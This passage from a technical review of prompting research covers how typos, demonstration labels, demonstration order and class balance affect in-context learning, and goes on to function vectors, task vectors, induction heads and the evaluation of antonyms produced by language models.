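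The same experiments suggest which edits are risky. Typos usually changed the hidden states most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Liu and Chu measured changes in hidden states rather than wrong answers, so their results are a reason to proofread a prompt but don't show how much a typo reduces accuracy.

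### Testing newer models

Most of these studies used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so their figures may not apply to the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) proposes a stricter test than a single try, using elementary tasks that people solve easily. It groups the prompts into families of four variants and measures whether a model keeps answering correctly across repeated runs and across the variants in a family.

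The questions are not classification tasks, and the measure combines instability between runs of one prompt with instability between prompt variants. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unusually sensitive to wording. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

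## What the examples in a prompt contribute

In Pecher and colleagues' tests, adding two demonstrations per class improved the answers more consistently than any other change. The reason is less clear, because a demonstration conveys several things at once. "A warm and clever family story. → positive" shows the format of the task, one of the permitted labels, the kind of text to expect and the rule that links texts to labels. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much of that rule a model picks up, although a person would probably take it to be the point of the example.

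### Taking a demonstration apart

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried to separate these contributions by spoiling one at a time. They tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Each model answered in two ways. The direct method is ordinary label-probability scoring. The channel method works in reverse and picks the label that makes the text most probable:

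ŷ = argmax_{y ∈ L} P(x | y)

The table shows how each kind of damage would change a film-review demonstration, and how far the scores fell.

| Spoiled part | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A warm and clever family story. → negative (a random label) | 0 to 5 points |
| Kind of text | The museum is closed on Mondays. → positive | 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups |
| Label set | A warm and clever family story. → lantern | 5 to 16 points with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
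| Format | A warm and clever family story. (no label) | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

The tests of text and label set already used random labels, so those losses come on top of the loss for the rule. With the direct method, MetaICL, a small model with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 95% of its classification gain from real demonstrations when the prompt paired unrelated sentences with random labels.

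### Random labels

Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues conclude that the models use a prompt to identify a task they can already do, and don't learn a new one from it, if learning means picking up the link between texts and labels.

Random labels are a weaker test than they sound, because in a task with two labels a random label is right half the time. With the direct method, GPT-J and two other models were also often no better than guessing in classification even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. When every label was wrong, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above its score without demonstrations.

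Yoo and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the averages hide large differences between tasks. They fitted a line to each dataset's results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · s

Here s is the percentage of demonstrations with the correct label. Over 17 classification datasets, the average slope β₁ was 0.309 in this set-up, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower performance by about 31 points. The slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for a hate speech dataset. Majority-label bias may explain part of the highest slope. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, flipping every label also makes "hate" the most common label in the prompt.

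They also measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

GLER = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score without demonstrations)

The "ground-truth label effect ratio" is the share of the gain from demonstrations that depends on correct labels. If a model scores 50% without demonstrations, 70% with randomly labeled ones and 80% with correctly labeled ones, the ratio is 10/30, or one third.

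Much of the disagreement over whether examples need correct labels comes from differences in experimental set-up. Correct labels seemed to matter little when the channel method was tested on five datasets and scored by macro F1. They mattered much more when Yoo and colleagues tested the direct method on all 17 datasets and scored it by accuracy. Accuracy depended least on correct labels in tasks where the model barely beat guessing. Contextual calibration reduced this dependence while generally raising accuracy, which suggests that wrong labels lower accuracy partly through label bias.

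Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured probabilities as well as accuracy. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most the prompt could hold. With Llama 2 70B, random labels lowered the average log probability of the correct answer on all nine datasets. It fell by 0.51 on SST-2 and by 0.80 on AG News, so the correct label on AG News was typically less than half as probable (e^−0.80 = 0.45). The drop grew as the prompt got longer, so a test with 16 demonstrations understates it.

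A model can therefore classify fairly well from a short prompt with bad labels, especially if the model is small and the task is familiar. The broader claim that models ignore the labels is false.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Flipped labels are a harsher test because the prompt contradicts the meaning of the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labeled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", and swapped labels in the same way in five other tasks. The answer key kept the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score well below 50%. With 16 demonstrations per class, the accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored about 10% if it had applied the flipped labels as accurately as the normal ones. The original GPT-3 models never fell much below 50%, and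 small models in other families changed their answers little.

The same researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot, which again suggests that larger models learn more of the rule from the prompt.

Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM 8B, an instruction-tuned Google model, beat its base model by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". But with flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, whereas one base model fell to 31%. Wei and colleagues infer that the tuning makes models rely more on the ordinary meaning of labels. This can't be true of every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and readily followed the flipped labels.

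Kossen and colleagues reject the idea that small models ignore flipped labels. Their smaller models partly learned the flipped rule, but their predictions were less confident than under the normal rule, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing this gap. An instruction that announced the flip helped at first but later made no difference. They conclude that demonstrations cannot overcome preferences from pretraining. That goes a little too far, because they tested only as many demonstrations as models from 2023 could take as input.

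Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are the accuracies (%) of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, excluding unreadable replies.

| Dataset | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| AG News | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
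| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 |

The "override rate" that the paper reports would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do that. The rate therefore can't support the paper's main claim, that small models cannot flip their labels. The accuracies are more informative. On SST-2, the model followed the flipped rule about half the time. The loss on sentiment tasks grew from 5–10 points with one flipped demonstration to over 40 with eight, and there is no reason to think it would stop there. On QQP, even flipped demonstrations raised accuracy by 31 points, which supports Min and colleagues' view that much of the benefit of demonstrations doesn't come from the rule.

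The trend with model size therefore still holds, but no sharp line separates small models that ignore flipped labels from large ones that follow them. Further training can also change this behaviour. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. Afterwards, models of every size followed flipped labels much better than ordinary instruction-tuned models did, although the training contained no flipped labels.

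Few users want to flip labels, but some use a word in an unusual sense, as Financial PhraseBank does with "positive". Kossen and colleagues found that models learn arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones. It is probably better to rename a class like "positive", for example to "good for the share price", than to add demonstrations that conflict with the word's usual meaning.

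### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain much of the dispute by distinguishing two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the texts and labels, so it doesn't matter how they are paired. In task learning, the model learns a new rule from the pairs.

They measured recognition with random labels. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels, which they randomly reassigned to the classes for every test text. Across 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing. With arbitrary labels, small models gained almost nothing from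 extra demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with normal labels. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters with 16 demonstrations, where accuracy comes mostly from recognition.

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

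A model that seems to learn a new task could still be recognising a very general one. Kossen and colleagues tried to rule this out using private messages between two of the paper's authors. Each model had to identify which of the two wrote each message, and their writing styles could not have been in its training data. Every model except one small Falcon model did better than guessing. The models may have known what identifying an author involves, but they must have learned from the prompt which style belonged to whom.

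### The structured task hypothesis

*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model handles a new task by chaining familiar ones. For example, to label reviews "foo" or "bar", it could judge the sentiment and then translate "positive" into "bar".

Their first evidence comes from Llama 2 70B. When they replaced the label words with random tokens, its macro F1 started near chance and rose above 80% as they added demonstrations. When they instead replaced the words in the reviews by a fixed scheme, its macro F1 stayed at or below chance. A logistic regression trained on the same altered demonstrations reached about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing. They take this as evidence that the model isn't running a general learning algorithm, whose performance shouldn't depend on what the words mean. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because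 relabelling changes two to four words, while altering the reviews changes nearly every word in the text. The regression also beat guessing by only 9 points.

They then tested the relabelling step alone. The prompt contained 32 pairs of a class name and a replacement word, and the model had to give the replacement for one of those class names. The model didn't have to classify any text, so the scores below (macro F1 in %) measure only how well it learned the new names.

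| Replacement | SST-2 (2 classes) | AG News (4) | DBPedia (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Related keyword | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| Antonym | 97.0 | 99.9 | 84.5 |
| Random token | 93.2 | 93.8 | 59.8 |

A score of 59.8% is low for a task that only requires looking up an answer in the prompt. A linear model trained on the same random pairs scored 99.9%. The language model had already learned synonym and antonym relations, so the ranking fits the hypothesis. However, the random tokens came from the language model's whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments, and this may explain some of the gap.

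If a model chains the two steps, it should classify texts better under new names that it learns more easily. Across 500 random sets of names, Li, Hou and colleagues found correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 between how well the model learned the names and how well it classified texts under them. The correlations are positive, as predicted, but explain at most 18% of the variation. The hypothesis is plausible for relabelled tasks, but the evidence comes from a single model family.

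### The order of the demonstrations

Four demonstrations can appear in 4! = 24 orders. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and accuracy on SST-2 ranged from about 50% to over 85%. A good order for one model was often bad for another. One order gave 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model but 51.6% with the next smaller one. The rankings of the orders for the 2.7 and 175 billion parameter versions of GPT-3 correlated at only 0.05.

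Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every text the same label, so they could be found without an answer key. Lu and colleagues had the model write some texts of its own, classified these under each order, and calculated the entropy of the predicted labels:

E = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the share of texts that received label v, and E is highest when all labels are equally common. Choosing the orders with the highest E raised the larger GPT-2 model's accuracy on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, close to the 86.1% with the best orders. Like batch calibration, the method assumes that the classes are about equally common. There was little need for it with the largest GPT-3 model on SST-2, where accuracy averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But the same model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points in separating subjective from objective sentences.

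Order matters less in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The standard deviation averaged 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the demonstrations changed. A standard deviation of 2 points typically puts the best and worst of ten orders about 6 points apart. GPT-5 nano was a little more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to the choice of demonstrations (2.0).

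For classification, testing 16 to 32 orders of the examples on a set of labelled texts was enough to find one with 98% of the best order's accuracy. About 250 labelled texts were enough to make the choice stable. An average order is usually only a few points less accurate than the best, so choosing the order this way usually adds little. Someone with 250 labelled texts may gain more by drawing the prompt's examples from them.

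### Class balance and similar examples

Choosing demonstrations at random can leave a rare class out of the prompt. The alternative is to include the same number for every class, which Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues tested in almost 10,000 experiments in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (2025). They used four datasets and three open models, and varied whether the classes ran from most to least common or the reverse, and whether the demonstrations alternated between classes or were grouped by class.

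Balancing the examples in the prompt helped the rarest class most. In a set of tweets labelled with four emotions, only 9% express optimism. The table gives the F1 score for optimism.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Balanced, random order | Balanced, in blocks, rarest class last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.637 |

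The rarest class did best when its examples came last, probably because of recency bias. However, most of the gain came from balancing the examples across classes, and the largest model gained less than 2 points in all.

For overall performance, the researchers recommend alternating the demonstrations between classes, starting with the most common one. The evidence is weak. This order raised the average by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by less than a point for the other two models, compared with a random order. About three quarters of the 1.5 points come from a single sarcasm dataset, whose two classes are nearly the same size. Ordering by class size should hardly matter there, so the gain may have another cause.

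With dozens of classes, even one demonstration per class makes the prompt long. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, used a search model to find labelled examples similar to each new text and included only those in the prompt. With OPT and LLaMA models, this approach set new records for few-shot classification on three intent datasets without fine-tuning. Grote and colleagues later used it with customer messages, and similar demonstrations also removed the lopsided results in Patel and colleagues' tests on computer logs. If the search fails, however, the right class may be missing from the prompt.

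### From a few examples to thousands

Early studies suggested that a few demonstrations were enough. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight. Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy on SST-2 levelled off quickly but the model's probabilities kept improving, so extra demonstrations can still help someone who relies on the model's confidence.

Accuracy also rises with more demonstrations in diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that fills in masked text instead of continuing it. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that going from 1 to 16 demonstrations raised accuracy in all 16 combinations of model and task. The comparison kept the question and the earlier demonstrations fixed while adding new ones, so easier questions can't explain the gain.

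Prompts can now hold far more than 16 examples. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy could keep rising up to thousands of examples. Shuffling the examples mattered less than in short prompts, but grouping them by label could lower accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the model attending to similar examples rather than learning the task better. If so, retrieving only the similar examples should give much of the benefit with less computation.

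Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that more demonstrations helped with classification and summarization but had no clear effect on translation and reasoning. They also distinguished tasks where a few similar examples are enough from tasks where the model has to use all the examples. The best models did well on the first kind with up to 64,000 tokens of examples, but many models got much worse on the second kind at only 16,000 tokens.

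A long prompt can also fail when a task has many labels. In *Long-Context LLMs Struggle with Long In-Context Learning* (2025), 15 models did well on easier classification tasks but struggled with one that has 174 labels, and they favoured labels that appeared late in the prompt. These tests are old enough that current models may do better.

### When examples hurt

Correct demonstrations sometimes lower accuracy. In Krishna Kumar's tests, eight demonstrations lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on MRPC by almost 5 points, and majority-label bias can make even one harmful. A model that can already do the task has less to gain from demonstrations. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test for models that take images as well as text, found that demonstrations barely helped instruction-tuned models and sometimes hurt them slightly, while some base models improved by more than 10 points.

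Worked solutions are a particular risk for models trained specifically for reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) tested such models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Mathstral solved 83.8% of the problems without demonstrations, but at most 74.1% with human-written solutions as demonstrations. A Qwen model fell from 88.6% to 83.4%. Presumably the models copied the style of the human solutions when their own methods worked better. A classification prompt that shows only labels has no solutions to copy, so this result may not apply to it.

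Demonstrations can still help when they contain something the model lacks. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), models predicted dementia from medical histories. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Demonstrations with written explanations raised ROC-AUC from 0.552 to 0.648, while asking the models to reason without demonstrations gave only 0.563. One model, Qwen3-8B, never gave a patient a risk above 0.35 without demonstrations, but its scores reached 0.85 with them. The examples therefore changed how the model used the risk scale as well as how it ranked patients, although 0.648 is still too low for a useful diagnosis.

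The same holds for much stronger models when the task is new to them. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a puzzle in which fruit names form a network and the model must work out the layout from the prompt. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, got more than 80% right after 32 demonstrations. Its performance changed clearly when the researchers shuffled the path through the network, so it was using the layout and not just ruling out unlikely answers.

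## Antonyms and other one-word relations

A bare word such as "hot" doesn't specify the task, and using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. Todd and colleagues tested models on six tasks: finding an antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English into French, putting a verb into the past tense and making a noun plural. Llama 2 70B was right only 8.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-J.

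### Extracting a function vector

To find out what demonstrations change inside the model, Todd and colleagues first ran GPT-J on antonym prompts with demonstrations and averaged the last token's hidden state after layer 12. They then added this average to the hidden state for a new word given without demonstrations, and GPT-J produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contains information about the task, along with a lot else.

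For a cleaner signal, they turned to the attention heads, because anything the last token receives from the demonstrations has to come through them. They ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations each and averaged every head's output at the last token. For head j in layer ℓ, task t and the set of prompts P_t, the average is

ā_(ℓj)^t = (1/|P_t|) Σ_i a_(ℓj)(p_i)

They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, giving demonstrations like "big → late, hot → poor, early → small". Such a prompt still shows the format and the kind of word to expect, but no rule. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer y rose:

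CIE = P(y | p̃, a_(ℓj) := ā_(ℓj)^t) − P(y | p̃)

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Its average over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks gives the head's overall score:

AIE = average of CIE over all tasks and shuffled prompts

The best head in GPT-J scored about 0.05, so on its own it made the right answer about 5 percentage points more likely. Todd and colleagues took the ten best of GPT-J's 448 heads, a set they call A, and added up their averages:

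v_t = Σ_{(ℓ,j) ∈ A} ā_(ℓj)^t

This sum is the function vector for task t. Every task uses the same ten heads, and only their average outputs differ. Applying the vector means adding it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 in GPT-J). The table gives accuracy in %, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Bare word | Bare word, with vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector |
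|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model had answered correctly after ten demonstrations, so a score of 57.5% means the vector recovered a little over half of those correct answers. But when they repeated the GPT-J test without this selection, the results hardly changed.

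Shuffled demonstrations were much better than none even without the vector. This resembles what Min and colleagues found with random labels in classification.

Results also varied widely between tasks. In GPT-J, the vector gave 83.2% on capital cities, 48.2% on antonyms and 19.7% on past tenses. In a wider set of tasks, it had little effect on several, including synonyms and the sentiment of film reviews. A function vector is therefore not a general replacement for demonstrations.

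The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues put a word in place of x, added the vector at each step, and counted the answer as correct if the accepted antonym appeared within five tokens.

| Start of the sentence | GPT-J | GPT-J with the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
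| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

Low scores are expected without the vector, since an antonym would not normally appear in these places. In the last row, GPT-J with the vector wrote that "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct", so the vector overrode an explicit request for a synonym.

### Why "antonym" is not a fixed shift

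In earlier word-vector models, adding a vector to one word could lead to a related word. The step from "Italy" to "Rome" is roughly the same as the step from "France" to "Paris", so one fixed shift can take many countries to their capitals. A function vector might seem to be another shift of this kind.

For antonyms, that is impossible. Suppose that a shift a turns each word's vector into its antonym's:

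big + a = small

small + a = big

Substituting one equation into the other gives big + 2a = big. The shift a must then be zero, which would make "big" and "small" the same vector.

No single shift a can take "big" to "small" and also "small" to "big", even approximately. To bring "big" closer to "small" than to its starting point, the shift has to cover more than half the distance in that direction, but to bring "small" closer to "big", it has to cover more than half the distance in the opposite direction.

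Todd and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to any cyclic task. Seven steps of "next day" lead from Sunday back to Sunday, so a fixed shift would again have to be zero. Yet their vector for "next item" made GPT-J output "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Without it, GPT-J repeated the input word in all three cases.

A function vector can do this even though it is also a fixed vector, because the later layers process it together with the word, and their computation isn't a simple addition. When Todd and colleagues added the vector in the last third of the layers, where too little computation remained, its effect fell to almost nothing. If the vector were just a shift towards the answer, it should have worked there too.

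They also checked whether the vector just makes certain words more likely. Decoding the antonym vector directly gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which relate to opposition but are rarely the answer. A substitute vector built to match the probabilities of the 100 most likely words produced 4.8% correct antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original. A substitute that matched the whole vocabulary reached 39.6%, but this is weak evidence for the word-boosting explanation because that substitute was probably close to a copy of the original. Matching some 50,000 probabilities leaves little freedom in a vector of about 4,000 numbers.

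### Prompts that mix both directions

A task vector is similar to a function vector but simpler. The program copies the whole hidden state at the last arrow of a few-shot prompt, rather than selecting heads, and puts it at the arrow of a new prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that the copied state behaves like a single demonstration that blends all those in the original prompt.

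If a task vector acts as a demonstration, it is an unusually good one. On nine tasks involving tenses, plurals and antonyms, Llama-13B scored 12.4% with no demonstrations, 56.2% with one ordinary demonstration and 84.0% with three. With a task vector taken from ten demonstrations, and none in the prompt, it scored 85.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the vector, because the researchers reported the layer that gave the highest accuracy.

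The proposal also predicts a weakness. In a simplified transformer, a single demonstration that pairs input u with output v lets the model learn only the map

W = v uᵀ

The map's output is always a multiple of v. If the map turns x into y and y back into x, both must be multiples of v, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the map to y gives x = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. The map can therefore copy a word's vector or reverse its sign, but it can't handle a general two-way task such as translating English words into French and French words into English.

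To test this, the researchers gave Llama-7B ten demonstrations at a time, all in one direction or in a mixture of both. The table gives percentage accuracy, first for ordinary few-shot prompts and then for task vectors.

| Task | Prompt, forward | Prompt, backward | Prompt, mixed | Vector, forward | Vector, backward | Vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 83 | 82 | 54 | 84 | 70 | 35 |
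| Present–past tense | 98 | 99 | 52 | 91 | 96 | 33 |
| Lower–upper case | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 | 55 |

On antonyms, mixed prompts scored 83% and the task vector scored 73%. The vector failed on every mixed task except antonyms and plain copying.

The theory fits the vector's failures well, but it doesn't explain why ordinary prompts also lost nearly 30 points on French and 46 on tenses. Those prompts contained ten separate demonstrations, which aren't subject to the limit. But a mixed prompt has fewer demonstrations of each of its two rules, and the model has to work out which rule applies to the new word. This is manageable for upper and lower case but apparently much harder for "go" and "went".

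A prompt for antonyms can include both "hot → cold" and "cold → hot" without becoming ambiguous, because the relation is symmetric and both examples follow the same rule. Translation, tense, and the relation between "robin" and "bird" have a direction, so all the demonstrations in a prompt for one of these should run in the same direction.

The paper explains the exception by treating an antonym as a change of sign, c = −1. That can't be literally true of the whole vector. If the vector for "cold" were the exact negative of the vector for "hot", the two would point in opposite directions, while "hot" and "warm" would be close. But *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 represent synonym pairs and antonym pairs as almost equally close. A sign change might still describe the one property on which the words differ, such as temperature.

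### The heads behind in-context learning

Before function vectors, the leading explanation for in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a prompt contains "hot → cold" and later "hot →", an induction head finds the earlier "hot" and makes "cold" a more likely next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. Literal copying doesn't help with antonyms, since the new word normally hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt.

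Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head on how strongly it continued a repeated string of random tokens, and separately on how much it restored correct answers in Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts. The top 2% on each score were mostly different heads, with no overlap in seven models and 5% to 15% overlap in the rest.

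Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also reduced accuracy, but mainly because some of them also scored high as function-vector heads. When they left those heads on, disabling the remaining induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads.

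Yin and Steinhardt's finding is somewhat circular, because they chose the function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers and then found that few-shot answers depend on them. They reduced the problem by using different tasks to choose the heads and to test them. The earlier work used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, so their result doesn't simply refute it. In all but the smaller models, disabling induction heads affected that measure more than disabling function-vector heads did.

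Function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. In saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that simple copying helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism, but they didn't test this by removing induction heads during training.

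### What counts as a right antonym

These experiments explain how a model recognises the antonym task, but they give only a rough idea of how good its antonyms are, partly because the answer keys are narrow. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector for "static", the tokens that gained most included "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic", which each became roughly 40 to 55 times as probable. All three are defensible antonyms, but the key accepts at most one of them.

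People also know several antonyms for a word, though they largely agree on the first. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) asked four people to complete sentences such as "a day is the opposite of a …" with up to five nouns each. Together they gave an average of about four different words per sentence, while the answer key, based on the dictionary-like database WordNet, accepted an average of only 1.1. Their most common answer was still in the key 90% of the time.

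Some disagreements come from words with several senses. The opposite of "light" is "dark" for a room and "heavy" for a suitcase, and neither the word alone nor the instruction to give its opposite shows which sense is meant. Cao, Yamada and colleagues accept antonyms of any sense, which is a fair way to score the model but doesn't help a user who needs a particular one. Adding a short phrase, such as "light, as in a light suitcase", would probably help more than adding demonstrations with other words.

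Other words, such as "table" or "purple", have no clear antonym, but a model that has just seen ten antonym pairs will still produce some word. Both tests used only words with an antonym in the key, so their scores don't measure how often a model invents one for a word that has none. In one of Todd and colleagues' examples, GPT-J with the antonym vector completed a sentence about "marriage" with "divorce", which is a contrast but arguably not an opposite. A prompt for an open-ended word list should allow "none" as an answer.

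Giving a synonym instead of an antonym is a much worse error than giving a correct antonym that is missing from the answer key, but accuracy counts them the same. The mistake is easy to make because synonyms and antonyms appear in similar sentences. Soup, for example, can be hot, warm or cold. Diera and Scherp found that closeness hardly separates the two relations, but their probe of Llama 3.1's hidden states identified antonyms almost perfectly. The information needed to avoid the mistake therefore seems to be present, though the model may not use it when it answers. Synonyms seem to be harder. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports persistently poor results on synonymy, and finds that antonymy depends more than other relations on the particular words in the pair.

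Asking the model for the antonym of its answer catches few of these errors. If the model answers "large" for "big" and then "big" for "large", it returns to the first word even though both answers are wrong. The check can also reject correct answers, as when the model answers "difficult" for "simple" and then "easy" for "difficult".

### How accurate the answers are

Few accuracy figures from 2025 and 2026 are for current models producing antonyms, and most of the usable figures come from older models. The 83% on mixed prompts, for example, dates from 2025 but is for Llama-7B. Antonyms are still a popular task for studying how models work, and *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) includes them among 17 tasks for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

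Todd and colleagues also tested a harder version of the task, in which they kept the items that models get wrong. The model had to give the antonym of the last word in a list. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J was right 25% of the time, Llama 2 13B 53% and Llama 2 70B 67%. Llama 2 70B scored 98% when asked to make the last word plural instead, so it could clearly find the right word in the list. The gap must come from the antonyms, and some of it surely comes from the answer key, since a noun usually has one plural but often several opposites.

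Llama-3 8B was the best model on antonyms in the sentence test by Cao, Yamada and colleagues, scoring 57% against 90% for humans. The human score is based on the most common answer from a group of four, so one person might score lower. The models were given no demonstrations, so they may have known some antonyms but continued the sentence in another way. A modern assistant given a clear instruction would probably score much higher than 57%.

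Cao, Yamada and colleagues also measured how often each word of a pair was among the top five answers for the other. This was true of 88% of antonym pairs for people and 67% for Llama-3 70B. For synonym pairs, the figures were 65% and 34%, so both people and the model did better on antonyms.

The most recent test, *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026), reversed the task. It gave 17 models pairs of dictionary definitions and asked whether the things defined were antonyms, a kind and its category, or a part and its whole. Using definitions avoids the ambiguity of words like "day", which is the opposite of "night" when it means daylight but includes night when it means 24 hours. Models had to answer correctly for both orders of each pair, without reasoning first. The table gives F1 for antonyms, averaged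 over combinations of five languages, for the newest and largest models in the test.

| Model | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Despite GPT-5.6 Luna's drop, demonstrations made the models better at spotting real antonyms. Averaged over all 17 models, the share of antonym pairs they got right in both orders rose from 50% to 73%. The problem is false alarms. Only 78 of the 3,069 pairs are antonyms, so a model that wrongly labels even a small share of the other pairs as antonyms will have low precision.

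Rough estimates from the published averages suggest that, without demonstrations, a typical model found about 40 of the real antonyms and wrongly labelled about 190 other pairs as antonyms in both orders. With five demonstrations, it found about 57 but wrongly labelled nearly 300. One of the five demonstrations was always an antonym pair, although antonyms make up less than 3% of the data. This may have led the models to overuse the label.

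The scores are also noisy because there are so few antonym pairs, as Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka acknowledge. Naming the relation between two definitions is also a different skill from producing an antonym. A model could fail to recognise "the time after sunset" and "the time after sunrise" as opposites and still give "day" as the antonym of "night" every time.

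## Word translation

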